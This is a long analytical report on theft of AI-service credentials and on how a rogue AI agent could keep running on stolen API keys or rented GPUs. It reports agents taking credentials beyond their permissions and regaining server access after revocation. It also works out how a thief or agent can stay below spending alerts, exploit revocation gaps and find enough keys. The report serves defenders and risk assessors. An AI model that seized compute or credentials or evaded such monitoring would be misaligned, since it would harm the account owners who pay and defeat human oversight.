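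Training may also make such behaviour more common. Air and colleagues note that developers are training models to pursue long tasks with less supervision. An agent is more likely to finish a long task if it keeps running and has more resources, so successful training could unintentionally favour agents that keep themselves running and gather resources. But Air and colleagues also acknowledge that current models may have no lasting drive to copy themselves. Consistent with this, the institute saw no spontaneous attempts.

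However, an agent with no wish to survive could still steal compute to finish a task. If its model access were about to run out halfway through, it could use an exposed API key to continue. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they lacked a file or an answer. Stealing compute to finish a task seems a more likely first case of unprompted LLMjacking than an agent fleeing to avoid being shut down.

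A developer could fairly easily test whether a budget shortage leads agents to use credentials they find. It could give agents a long, ordinary task and too small a budget to complete it, leave a decoy API key among their files, and count how many use the key, how many ask for a larger budget and how many stop. It could then repeat the test with enough budget and compare the results. None of the studies and incidents above includes that comparison.

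## Spotting a thief who holds a valid key

If an agent continued its task on a stranger's API key, the provider would accept its requests as the stranger's own. The stranger already pays for the model, so a defender has to look for changes in how the account is used.

Legitimate AI use can also jump suddenly, which makes a thief harder to spot. Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026) reports that some customers of Databricks, which sells data and AI software, went from spending almost nothing on AI to accidentally running up monthly bills of tens of millions of dollars. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026). A consultant quoted in Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) claims that a client spent half a billion dollars in one month after setting no limits on its staff's use of Claude.

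The consultant named no client, and Databricks was launching a product to control such bills, so both had some reason to tell dramatic stories. But even honest mistakes costing only millions of dollars would exceed the largest known theft, which was about $1 million. So the size of a bill can't show whether a thief or an employee ran it up.

### What the customer and the provider can each see

A customer knows its own projects, staff and bills. It knows whether a team launched a product yesterday, and it can ask a developer whether she made an odd request. But its records may be incomplete. *Cloud Service Hijacking*, a guide from the security company Red Canary, last updated in 2025, explains that cloud providers usually record administrative actions by default, but customers must turn on the fuller records of everyday requests, sometimes at extra cost.

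The provider sees the origin and rate of every customer's calls and, where its policies and contracts allow, their contents. If a mixer sends requests through 40 victims' keys from one server, each victim sees at most one unfamiliar address, but the provider sees 40 unrelated customers apparently sharing a machine.

Anthropic made comparisons of this kind when it identified the AI laboratories behind three campaigns to copy its models' abilities. It used internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. The prompts also differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. Those campaigns used fraudulent accounts, so they show that a provider can link accounts, but not that it can tell a thief's requests from the owner's within one account. If an agent used a single stolen key, the provider would have no second account to compare.

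The provider also doesn't know what its customers are planning. *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a post by a customer using the name zanbezi, describes a flood of automated Gemini requests unrelated to how many people were using the company's product. Google classified the charges as valid because the requests came from the customer's own project, and refused to reduce the bill.

### Signals and their innocent causes

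| Signal | How soon it can appear | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Spending above the baseline | Ten minutes to a day or more, depending on the billing data | A product launch, a large test, a program stuck in a loop |
| A model, region or address never used before | Within minutes | A newly released model, a travelling employee, a move to another data centre |
| A new user or key, or a newly enabled AI service | Within minutes of the change | A new colleague, a routine key replacement, a first AI project |
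| A quota request | Before the extra capacity is available | A growing project |
| A burst of refused calls | Within minutes | Wrong permissions, a faulty program, a provider short of chips |

These times assume that the customer has switched on the right records and that somebody reads the alerts.

Spending is the broadest signal, because every theft of paid compute adds to it, but the figures often arrive late. AWS checks for unusual spending about three times a day, using cost data that may be up to 24 hours old. The check now compares rolling 24-hour periods instead of incomplete calendar days, which removes one source of delay (AWS, 2025). It still needs ten days of history for a service the customer has just started using, so an intruder who switches on AI services in an account that never used them could finish before the check covers those services.

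The AWS check also does not cover models that outside companies sell through AWS, including Claude on Bedrock, the target of the first LLMjacking attack. Customers need a separate budget alert for those.

Even a correctly set alert can come too late. zanbezi's company had a budget alert at €80 and another for unusual costs, and both arrived a few hours late. By the time the company reacted, the recorded cost was about €28,000. The final bill rose to over €54,000 as delayed charges for earlier use came in.

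A spending cap stops both thieves and customers, so it works without telling them apart. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly caps that developers can set for each project. A Google employee replying to zanbezi said that accounts in the lowest paid tier now stop at $250 a month by default, with a reporting delay of about ten minutes. A company whose product depends on the model may set its cap high to avoid cutting off its own customers, which also lets a thief use more before the cap is reached.

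Changes in how a credential is used can appear much sooner than the cost. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, gained a set of alerts for AI use on 14 July 2026, according to Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた* (2026). As AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* explains, the service learns which models each user or program normally calls, from which addresses and with what software, and raises an alert when these change significantly. A separate alert covers unusual numbers of tokens, but only when other unusual signs accompany them.

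Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes a similar alert for new locations. In its sample record, a user normally based in the United States appears in Belgium, where that user hadn't been seen in the previous 30 days. The alert follows about 80 seconds later, though one sample doesn't establish the usual delay. The alert is rated low severity, as GuardDuty's AI alerts are by default, so a busy security team may leave it until later. The low rating is reasonable, since Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* acknowledges that valid requests can trigger its own access alert.

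A customer can make these alerts more reliable by reducing the number of normal usage patterns. If a company sends all its requests through one gateway, a program that checks and forwards them, any request from elsewhere is suspicious. Unit 42 recommends a gateway, though its parent company sells one. The signal is clearest at a company that uses no generative AI, where Red Canary advises treating any call to a model as an alert.

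On AWS, the type of credential can also help expose a thief. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes a rule that checks every ten minutes for a long-lived access key being used to list the available models and then call one. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, rates this as high severity because most legitimate programs on Bedrock use short-lived credentials. A developer trying out Bedrock with a long-lived key would also trigger the rule. The rule doesn't help with the API keys that AI developers sell, because their ordinary customers use long-lived keys too.

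A thief may create new keys or enable new services to gain more access, so both are worth watching for. Google Cloud's list of alerts for AI services includes one for a long-unused service account that suddenly becomes active. GuardDuty could already detect suspicious attempts to turn off the recording of prompts. An administrator might turn it off to save storage costs, but Unit 42 warns that thieves with a privileged account can also disable logs, so it is worth quickly asking whoever made the change about it.

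A quota request is the only one of these signals that comes before the thief gets the extra compute. The provider could ask the account's owner to confirm it through a contact that the stolen credential does not control. Once machines are running, the provider may recognise the theft because many victims' machines are doing the same thing. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes the detection of a campaign that began on 2 November 2025 and used compromised credentials to mine cryptocurrency on customers' accounts. AWS was promoting its own product, but the case shows that a provider can detect theft from patterns across accounts.

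Refused calls can reveal a thief who is still working out what a credential allows. A rule in Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt* (2026) flags failed attempts to unlock a model, such as submitting the intended-use form without permission. One refusal is weak evidence because employees often lack permissions, but repeated refusals from an account that normally works without errors are more suspicious.

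An agent with an API key for a model the owner already uses would produce few of these signals. It would need no new user or quota, so the main signs would be extra spending and any change in address or software. Refused calls would appear only if the agent reached a rate limit.

### Three weeks at METR

The theft from METR shows that even heavy use can go unnoticed. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal machine rented from AWS. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, but the machine held an API key for METR's general account.

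The researcher had deliberately put the agents' control page on the internet, behind a Google login. An AI model had written much of the page's code, and a flaw in that code silently switched the login off, so for several days anyone could use the page. METR suspects that the thief found it by looking through newly registered websites for names connected with AI agents, then asked one of the agents for its API key. The thief also added a login credential to the machine to be able to return.

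The theft then continued for three weeks. METR gives three reasons why it did not notice:

- Its staff were used to large token counts. Tests of unreleased models also produced many strange errors, including false reports that METR had reached a rate limit.
- Its usage dashboard did not show every user the requests that a rate limit had blocked.
- The model developer's free credits produced no bill, and the key had no spending limit.

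The staff had learned from experience to discount errors, some of the remaining evidence was not visible on the dashboard, and no invoice arrived to prompt another look. METR discovered the theft on its own and then told the developer. It does not mention any earlier warning from the developer.

METR has changed a good deal since, though some of the changes would have helped only before the theft began.

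| Change | Would it have shortened the theft? |
|---|---|
| Clearer rules about keeping METR credentials on outside machines | No, though it might have prevented it |
| A security review before researchers put applications online | No, though a reviewer might have found the login flaw |
| More monitoring and fewer false alerts | Probably, if staff then took the rate-limit errors seriously |
| Spending alerts on keys where possible | Probably, if this key supported one and the threshold was low enough |
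| Monitoring for unusual use of API keys | Probably, and perhaps by the most |
| Credentials that expire sooner | Yes, unless the thief could also take the replacement |
| Narrower permissions | Probably not, since the key already opened only public models |
| A security lead and more security staff | Possibly, by making somebody responsible for following up alerts |

Expiry is the only change here that works even if nobody notices the theft. At the theft's average rate, a key that expired after seven days would have limited the loss to about $200,000. But this thief could return to the machine, and so might also have stolen a replacement key stored there.

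Monitoring could have caught the theft within hours, depending on what it measured. METR has not said whether the requests came from the researcher's machine, so an alert for new addresses might have found nothing. An alert on the number of tokens would have worked even without a bill, if METR could distinguish the theft from its own large tests. Giving each evaluation its own key would make that much easier.

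In May an outsider warned METR that other hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to advanced models. METR then watched them use AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses. An independent researcher separately told METR about a flaw that could have exposed unpublished test data. METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it.

### An alert at three times normal spending

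Suppose a company spends $1,000 a day on models and sets an alert for when a day's total passes $3,000. A thief who uses $30,000 of compute a day at a steady rate will trigger it in a little over two hours. If the cost data is ten minutes old and the company cuts off the key as soon as it gets the alert, the thief gets about $3,100 of compute. If the data is a day old, the thief gets about $30,000.

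A thief who takes just under $2,000 a day never triggers the alert. After 15 days, this thief has taken as much as the fast thief takes in a full day, and the theft can continue until somebody notices it some other way.

A thief who stays below the alert can run far fewer agents at once. At the earlier estimate of $144 a day for each agent, $30,000 a day supports 208 agents and $2,000 supports 13. The thief gives up about 93% of the daily compute to keep the credential working longer. A single agent can stay below the alert without giving up any compute, because it would raise the company's spending by only 14%.

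The company could set the alert lower:

| Alert threshold | Most a thief can take each day without an alert | Agents this supports | Days to take $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times normal | Just under $400 | 2 | 75 |
| 2 times normal | Just under $1,000 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 times normal | Just under $2,000 | 13 | 15 |
| 5 times normal | Just under $4,000 | 27 | 7.5 |

The first row resembles the default that AWS (2023) introduced for new users of its cost tool, which sends an alert when spending is over $100 and more than 40% above the expected amount. Even this alert would miss the single agent, and it would go off whenever the company's own use rose by half for a day. Staff who get many false alarms may start ignoring them, as METR's staff did with errors.

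An alert set at three times normal spending allows far more theft on a larger account. If a company spends $1 million a month, thieves could run about 460 agents without triggering it. The theft from METR averaged $28,600 a day, and the alert would have missed theft at that average rate if METR's own use was worth more than $14,300 a day. METR has not published its normal use. A long theft can also raise a baseline that updates automatically, so a large customer needs a fixed budget as well.

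Measuring each key's spending separately limits a thief much more tightly. If the company's $1,000 a day is spread evenly across 50 keys, each key normally costs $20 a day. With an alert set at three times that amount, a thief who holds one key can spend less than $40 a day undetected, which buys under seven hours of one agent's work. Separate alerts also cause more false alarms. If each key had one innocent spike a year, the company would get about one alert a week, and somebody would have to investigate every one.

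## Revoking leaked keys automatically, and what survives revocation

When a key appears in public code, the company that issued it can assume that thieves have found it and revoke it without such an investigation, even if nobody has misused it yet. Several issuers now do this automatically. GitHub searches the code on its site for credentials and reports many of the leaks they act on.

### From upload to revocation

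GitHub first tries to prevent the leak. Its push protection checks code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it contains a credential GitHub recognises. Users could turn this on from August 2023, and in February 2024 GitHub began turning it on by default for all uploads to public repositories. GitHub had detected over 1 million leaked credentials in public repositories in the first eight weeks of 2024, according to its *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024).

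Developers can override the block or turn push protection off, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub push protection now on by default for public repositories*. The block also covers only recent formats of each credential, because older formats cause more false alarms. GitHub may not cover new services right away. For example, it began blocking keys for the model service of VolcEngine, ByteDance's cloud business, by default only in July 2026, according to its *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026).

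GitHub runs secret scanning on public code. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns, each describing the format of one type of credential, including AWS access keys and several kinds of Anthropic key. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, the scan also covers discussions, wikis and npm packages, and repository owners cannot stop GitHub from reporting leaked credentials to the companies that issued them. GitHub reports a two-part credential, such as an AWS access key, only when both parts are in the same file. This reduces false alarms but may miss some real leaks.

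GitHub then sends the issuer the credential, its type and the address where it appeared. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* recommends treating every such credential as compromised, but lets the issuer decide how to respond.

OpenAI joined the programme in June 2021. GitHub (2021) said then that the process from upload to disabled key took "just a few seconds", though it published no measurements. Anthropic joined in August 2024, according to GitHub (2024). GitHub's *Secret scanning expands default pattern support* (2025) lists Azure OpenAI keys among the recent additions. It was published the month after Microsoft sued the Storm-2139 group over stolen keys of this kind.

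GitLab, a rival site, runs a similar system, but only for customers on its Ultimate plan. The system revokes leaked GitLab tokens and notifies AWS about leaked AWS keys (GitLab, *Automatic response to leaked secrets*).

### What each issuer does

AWS quarantines a leaked access key instead of revoking it, by attaching a list of forbidden actions to the user the key belongs to. The first version of this list dates from August 2020, and AWS last edited the newest version on 16 March 2026.

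The current list covers both kinds of compute a rogue agent would want. According to AWS, it blocks calling models on Bedrock, unlocking more models and starting machines, including those with GPUs. It also blocks creating users and access keys, changing permissions and reading stored files.

AWS was slower to cover Bedrock than GPU machines. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) reports that AWS added about 29 actions to the policy on 2 October 2024, including five Bedrock calls that Sysdig had seen thieves use. A quarantined key could therefore still have given access to Claude for almost five months after Sysdig's first report on LLMjacking. This may explain how thieves made 75,000 requests with a key that Permiso had deliberately leaked on GitHub, where AWS would normally have found it.

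Google Cloud disables the leaked key completely. *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* (Liu and Martucci, 2024) announced that this would be the default for new and existing customers from 16 June 2024. If a customer opts out, Google waits for signs of abuse before disabling the key. Warnings alone are often not enough, since project owners took no corrective action in 42% of leaked-key incidents after Google had tried to contact them, according to Google Cloud's *Want your cloud to be more secure?*

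That default covers service account keys. For the API keys that can open Gemini, Bitdefender reports that Google blocks those it knows have leaked.

OpenAI immediately disables any API key that it finds on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* promises automatic deactivation only for keys found in public GitHub repositories.

Anyone who finds a Hugging Face token can cancel it without having any rights over the account, and the token stops working immediately, according to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*. The site returns the same response whether or not the token exists, so a thief can't use the service to test stolen tokens. Hugging Face (2024) also announced that it would scan its own platform for credentials. Even so, OpenAI's agents found 14 of the site's user credentials in a public dataset in July 2026.

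Microsoft does not appear to publish a comparable promise for Azure OpenAI keys. It revoked the keys Storm-2139 stole, but that was part of a lawsuit. Microsoft's *GitHub Advanced Security secret scan patterns* describes a scanner that alerts customers who have enabled it and leaves revocation to them.

| Issuer | Leaks it acts on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Publicly exposed access keys | Quarantines the user |
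| Google Cloud (Liu and Martucci) | Publicly exposed service account keys | Disables the key unless the customer has opted out |
| Gemini (Bitdefender) | API keys known to have leaked | Blocks the key from Gemini |
| OpenAI | API keys on the public internet or in app stores | Disables the key |
| Anthropic | API keys in public GitHub repositories | Deactivates the key and emails the owner |
| Hugging Face | Tokens that anyone reports | Cancels the token and emails the owner |
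| Microsoft | Credentials in repositories where the customer enabled scanning | Alerts the customer |

### Why an issuer might not revoke a key

The owner's programs may depend on the leaked key. If a shop's website uses it to look up stock, revocation takes the shop offline until somebody installs a new key. Quarantine lets the program continue with any action not on the forbidden list, but a thief can do the same.

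The two methods now have almost the same effect on model access. AWS's current list blocks the owner's Bedrock calls as well as the thief's, so a customer-service chatbot running on the leaked key would stop under either method. A partial block is even less practical for an AI developer's API key, because calling models is usually all the key does.

Data Center Knowledge's *Leaked Access Keys* notes that Google now deactivates a leaked key "no matter whether applications crash". In *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports being unable to create standard keys or new projects after deleting a leaked Gemini key, on a day when testers were due to try the customer's app. This is one customer's account, and Google may have had reasons the customer did not know.

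GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) advises companies to consider replacing a GitHub token before reporting it for revocation, so that their programs keep working. Whether this saves money depends on how fast the thief spends. If an outage costs a company $5,000 an hour, taking an hour to install a replacement would have cost less than an hour's outage with METR's thieves, who spent about $1,200 an hour. It would have cost far more with the thief who supplied Jet Night, who spent about $125,000 an hour. An owner who has just found a leaked key cannot know how fast the thief will spend, so it is usually better to revoke first.

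The comparison also includes only the owner's money. If a rogue agent is using the key, other people may bear most of the harm, and they have no say in how long the owner waits to revoke it.

### The race between quarantine and theft

Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* (2023) provides the best measurement of how quickly AWS responds to leaked keys. The researchers repeatedly published AWS access keys on GitHub to study a cryptojacking campaign they called EleKtra-Leak, creating a new AWS account each time to avoid being recognised.

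AWS quarantined the exposed keys within two minutes. Unit 42 gives exact times for one attempt, in which AWS applied the quarantine at 13:30:22 and the thief's software began exploring the account at 13:34:15, almost four minutes later. Unit 42 concluded that the quarantine would have prevented the attack.

The researchers then removed the quarantine to see what the thief would do. The thief's software made more than 400 API calls in seven minutes and started several large machines in each region it could reach. It used them to mine cryptocurrency, but an agent with the same permissions could have started machines for its own purposes just as quickly.

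No later published test appears to measure both times for the same keys. The two-minute figure is three years old, and some decoy keys on GitHub have attracted their first visitor within about two minutes. A thief who arrives first has little time to run up charges. Even at the Jet Night supplier's rate, two minutes of use would cost about $4,200. But EleKtra-Leak's software made about one call a second, which is fast enough to create a new user and key within two minutes, and these may last much longer than the original key.

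The campaign continued despite the quarantine. Between 30 August and 6 October 2023, Unit 42 counted 474 machines mining for the same cryptocurrency wallet. It believes that these were probably AWS machines and that the thief may have found the victims' keys somewhere AWS was not looking.

### What revocation misses

Automatic revocation starts when a key leaks publicly, but many keys are stolen without a public leak. GitHub cannot detect keys that infostealers copy. Automatic revocation also could not have caught the best-documented large theft of model access, in which thieves got METR's key from a researcher's agent, because there was no public leak for GitHub to find.

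Other keys are public but outside the places that issuers search. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a tool that looks for keys on ordinary websites. Its makers then have to report the keys to each issuer. AWS takes these reports by email and Microsoft takes them through an online form. Both methods are much slower than GitHub's automated messages.

Thieves can also steal sessions, and a thief who is already logged in may stay logged in. OpenAI warns that adding a second login factor does not end existing sessions, and that logging out every device can take up to 30 minutes. GitHub's scanner recognises AWS session tokens and warns the repository's owner, but GitHub does not report the tokens to AWS.

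Thieves also create their own credentials. Help Net Security reports that some intruders in Google's cases created extra accounts to keep their access, and disguised one as an internal tool for reducing bills. Another intruder used a flaw in a company's LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. Revoking the first stolen key would not have removed these accounts or administrator credentials.

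AWS designed its quarantine to leave existing resources alone, so a machine that a thief has already started keeps running, even if the access key is deleted. This is another gap in revocation, and the most serious one where rogue agents are concerned. An agent that had loaded its own weights onto a GPU machine would keep its model until somebody stopped the machine or closed the account.

Revoking stolen credentials achieves little if agents can still get in another way, as OpenAI found with its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the events OpenAI described at a security conference. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI revoked the credentials its agents had taken on an internal server, deleted their messages and fixed the flaw they had used. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to exchange messages on the same server. They then found an outside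 organisation's credential in a public archive of old Pastebin posts, and later broke into the server again through a different flaw.

OpenAI had revoked the right credentials but left the agents running, with the same tasks and access to the same server. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials the agents had used there, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### An order of response

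The sources advise on parts of the response, and together they suggest this order for a stolen cloud credential:

1. Disable the credential, using an administrator account and a computer that the thief has not touched. If AWS has applied a quarantine, leave it in place.
2. End all sessions, and cancel any temporary credentials issued to the same user.
3. Find every user, key, role and service account created or changed since the theft, and disable those that nobody can explain.
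4. Stop the machines, hosted models and queued jobs that the thief started, in every region. Switch off any AI services the thief enabled.
5. Restore the billing limits, alerts and logs, since the thief may have changed them.
6. Close the original way in, such as an infected laptop or a faulty web page.
7. Issue a replacement with fewer permissions and an expiry date.
8. Check the request logs for several days, and ask the provider about the bill.

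The quarantine also prevents an AWS user from deleting its own keys, so the owner needs a second administrator for the first step. The second and third steps should follow within minutes. Otherwise, a thief with an open session can create new accounts while the owner is deleting the old ones.

If a live service needs the key, the replacement has to come sooner. It should not go onto the machine that leaked the first key, because the thief may still have access to that machine, as the thief in METR's case did.

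The last step relies on request logs because bills lag behind use. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who deleted every API key and then saw charges grow by $200 in 20 minutes. The bill alone can't show whether the thief had another credential or Google was still adding up earlier use.

If an API key can only call models, the owner can usually skip the third and fourth steps, unless the thief also has a login to the account.

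### Making a stolen credential worth less

Revocation can miss a theft completely, so some measures limit what a stolen credential yields even if nobody notices the theft. Short-lived credentials, for example, expire on their own. A short-term key for Bedrock lasts up to 12 hours, according to Prowler's *Bedrock's New API Keys*. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends giving every key an expiry date. For some programs, OpenAI offers short-lived tokens instead, which a program obtains by proving its identity to a service that OpenAI trusts. Hugging Face has a similar arrangement for automated software builds.

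Prowler points out that a short-term Bedrock key has all the permissions of the person who creates it, so a key created by an administrator has administrator permissions until it expires.

Narrow permissions limit what the thief can do in that time. Hugging Face tokens can give access to a single model, and Anthropic suggests separate keys for development, testing and live use. Windows Report's *Hackers Could Exploit Exposed Google API Keys to Access Gemini AI* says that new keys from Google's AI Studio will work only for Gemini by default. This protects the customer's other Google services but does not stop a thief who wants to use the model. Restricting the network addresses that can use a key is more useful against such a thief. OpenAI customers can block requests from unapproved addresses even when the key is valid, but this does not help if the agent is running on the customer's own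 machine.

Spending limits cap the loss directly. OpenAI lets customers turn a monthly limit into a hard stop, but it warns that spending may slightly exceed the limit and that the stop can block legitimate requests. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, a blog post by the software vendor Torii, reports that OpenAI removed its hard limits earlier in 2026 and brought them back on 22 July.

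Google automatically caps monthly spending on Gemini accounts. According to its billing page, the cap is $250 for new paying customers, $2,000 for those who have paid $100 and waited three days, and $20,000 to over $100,000 for those who have paid $1,000 and waited 30 days.

The table compares expiry dates with caps, using spending rates from earlier cases. It assumes that nobody notices the theft, that the owner spends nothing, and that a cap takes effect ten minutes late.

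| Limit | One agent at $144 a day | METR's thieves, $1,200 an hour | Supplier to Jet Night, $125,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expires after 1 hour | $6 | $1,200 | $125,000 |
| Expires after 12 hours | $72 | $14,400 | $1.5 million |
| Monthly cap of $250 | $251 | $450 | $21,000 |
| Monthly cap of $2,000 | $2,001 | $2,200 | $23,000 |
| Monthly cap of $20,000 | $4,320 in 30 days | $20,200 | $41,000 |

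The last column overstates the loss on small accounts, where rate limits would probably slow the thief. The table still shows that caps do most against a reseller who spends quickly, and expiry does most against a single agent. The agent could stay under a $20,000 cap indefinitely, but it would need a new credential every few hours if each one expired.

Google's automatic caps also rise faster than a customer's needs. The Mexican company that lost $82,314 normally spent about $180 a month, so its total spending would pass $1,000 in its sixth month. Its cap would then be at least $20,000, more than 100 times its usual monthly spending, unless the company set a lower one.

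Many of the strongest measures are optional:

| Measure | On by default? |
|---|---|
| Push protection for public uploads to GitHub | Yes, but developers can override it |
| GitHub's reports to issuers | Yes, and owners cannot turn them off |
| Disabling leaked Google service account keys | Yes, but customers can opt out |
| Blocking the creation of Google service account keys | For new organisations only, according to Google Cloud |
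| Caps on Gemini accounts | Yes |
| Lower caps on individual Gemini projects | No |
| Expiry dates on OpenAI keys | No |
| Hard spending limits at OpenAI | No |
| Address restrictions at OpenAI | No |

### Who pays for the stolen compute

The customer usually pays for what a thief runs on a stolen key. Anthropic compares an API key to a credit card number, because anyone who uses it runs up charges for the owner. Stephen and Babar say Gemini customers are responsible even for charges in the ten minutes before a spending cap takes effect. Unit 42 warns that the cost could bankrupt a small business, and reports that victims have very little recourse to recover the money. Google, for example, refused to reduce zanbezi's bill. Providers may forgive some bills privately, but no one has published how often.

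US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, so banks bear most of the loss and have a strong reason to spot fraud quickly. An AI provider that can charge the customer for stolen tokens has less reason to do so. It still loses something, since some victims cannot pay, others leave, and the thief uses chips that honest customers could have used. The automatic caps and key-disabling described above show that these losses have some effect on providers.

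Customers have a strong reason to prevent a huge bill, but many would rather accept a small risk of theft than let a hard limit take their product offline on its busiest day. METR had free credits, so it faced no bill, and the developer bore the cost of the stolen compute.

Neither a large customer nor the provider has much financial reason to pursue a single rogue agent. At $144 a day, the agent would cost the customer less than a few hours of an investigator's time, and the provider would receive payment for every request.

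## Judging how far credential theft defeats account vetting

If nobody has much financial reason to hunt for one agent using a stolen key, the checks that providers make before selling anything matter more. A stolen credential lets its holder avoid some of these checks permanently, but providers repeat others when the holder asks for more than the account already has.

### Which checks a thief meets

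The table lists the AWS checks and some others that apply only to existing customers. "Skipped" means the provider makes the check only once, before the theft. "Inherited" means the victim's answer still counts, so the thief benefits from it. "Met again" means the provider repeats the check after the theft.

| Check | With a stolen credential | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email and phone codes | Skipped | The account already exists |
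| Activation wait | Skipped | The services are already on |
| Second login factor | Skipped with a key or a live session | The provider asks for it only at login |
| Identity or business details | Inherited | The account keeps the victim's name, address and country |
| Payment method | Inherited | The victim's card or invoice covers the charges |
| Record of paid bills | Inherited | It can bring higher quotas and spending caps |
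| Current quotas | Inherited | They may be far above or below a new customer's |
| Quota increase | Met again | The provider may ask what the capacity is for |
| New model or AI service | Met again, unless approval is automatic | The victim may never have used it |
| New paid agreement | Met again | Somebody has to accept the terms |

Someone with an ordinary API key doesn't face the last three checks, because the key can't be used to make the requests they apply to, but they can use only what the account already has.

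Thieves have passed some of the later checks. An intruder described by CrowdStrike completed the requirements for model access in May 2026. Another, according to Google as quoted by TechRadar, signed victims' accounts up to pay-as-you-go agreements and then chose premium models. The outcome of the one well-documented GPU request is unknown. None of the reports on these cases mentions a provider turning a thief away because it doubted the requester's identity.

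Later checks on an account are weak against credential theft because the provider questions whoever holds the credential. The thief can fill in a form about intended use by describing the victim's real business, and an AI agent could presumably write a convincing description. A later check adds protection only if the answer has to come from someone the thief does not control.

### How many keys a lasting population needs

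Getting in once is enough for a short job. A group of agents that wants to keep running has to replace each key that stops working:

*agents sustained = new keys per day × lifetime in days × agents per key*

Multiplying the first two factors gives the average number of keys working at any moment. At the earlier estimate of 200 agents per key, 1,000 agents need five working keys. If each key lasts three weeks, the agents have to find a new one about every four days. If each lasts eight hours, they need 15 new keys a day, and if each lasts ten minutes, they need 720 a day.

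| Agents per key | New keys needed if each lasts three weeks | Eight hours | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | One every 4 days | 15 a day | 720 a day |
| 40 | 1.2 a day | 75 a day | 3,600 a day |
| 1 | 48 a day | 3,000 a day | 144,000 a day |

Few of these inputs are measurements. The figure of 200 is calculated from METR's actual loss, assumed prices and an assumed amount of text per agent. Three weeks is the measured length of the theft from METR. Eight hours is roughly how long the supplier to Jet Night used one victim's access, but Google did not report when or how that access ended. Ten minutes is an assumed time for a fast automatic response. Nobody has published the most important input, the number of new keys AI agents can find each day.

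The supply of leaked keys puts a rough ceiling on how many agents could run on them. GitGuardian's figures suggested that between 48,000 and 112,000 of the AI-service credentials leaked on public GitHub in 2025 worked when it found them, or about 130 to 310 a day. If each key lasted ten minutes, taking all of them would sustain only about 180 to 430 agents. A population of 1,000 agents would need between 5% and 11% of the supply if each key lasted eight hours, and fewer than one key in 500 if each lasted three weeks.

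All of that assumes keys that allow as much spending as METR's, and most probably allow much less. If each key hits a $250 spending cap, the time until revocation hardly matters. At $144 a day each, 1,000 agents would cost $144,000 and use up 576 such keys every day. A single agent would need a new key about every 42 hours. Small caps therefore hinder a large population of agents much more than a single agent.

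### Running out of keys

If keys turn up and fail at random, independently of each other, an operation that averages five working keys will have none about 0.7% of the time. A gap that short would barely affect a human reseller, but it could permanently stop agents that depend on the keys for their model, since without a model they can't look for another key.

| Average number of working keys | Average time to the first gap if each key lasts three weeks | Eight hours | Ten minutes |
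|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1,000 agents at 200 per key) | 20 months | 10 days | 5 hours |
| 1 (a single agent) | 5 weeks | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Real keys don't fail independently. When Google began to block exposed keys from Gemini, it acted on a list of thousands, and a thief who had collected only such keys could have lost them all at once. So the times in the table are probably too long. But they would be longer if ordinary software kept collecting keys during a gap, or if the agents bought access from a mixer with a bigger stock.

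The same condition limits how many agent-hours the search for a new key can take. The agents running on a key must together find at least one working replacement before it stops. With a three-week key, 200 agents have 100,800 agent-hours to do this, which seems easy for any agent that can find keys at all. They have 1,600 agent-hours with an eight-hour key and only 33 with a ten-minute key. An assessor could time how long agents take to find planted decoy keys and compare the results with these thresholds.

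Human thieves make the target harder to reach. They watch the same public places for leaked keys, and everyone who finds a key has to share it. Suppose an agent and a group of thieves share a key with a $250 cap, and the thieves spend as fast as METR's did, about $1,200 an hour. The key would reach its cap after about 12 minutes, when the agent would have used about $1.25 of compute. If the key had no cap, the agent would still have to share its rate limit with the thieves.

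### An agent that relies on a provider's model

An agent that calls a provider's model with a stolen API key bypasses almost all account vetting at entry. If the account already uses the model, the agent faces no further check and can send its first request immediately.

The provider can still refuse the agent's requests later. Running more agents would get more work done, including finding more keys, but it would also make them easier to recognise, because hundreds of copies of one program tend to send similar instructions from many unrelated accounts.

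The number of providers such an agent could use depends partly on hardware. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) that very little of the world's computing infrastructure can host the most capable models. If he is right, an agent that needs one of these models has few providers to choose from, and those companies could cut it off by sharing what they know about its requests.

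### An agent that runs its own weights

An agent with its own weights faces more obstacles at the start. Unless the victim already rents GPUs, the agent has to request GPU quota. It then needs time to set up. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and the larger Qwen model required moving about 119 gigabytes of weights. A ten-minute credential would expire too soon unless the thief had first used it to create a longer-lasting one.

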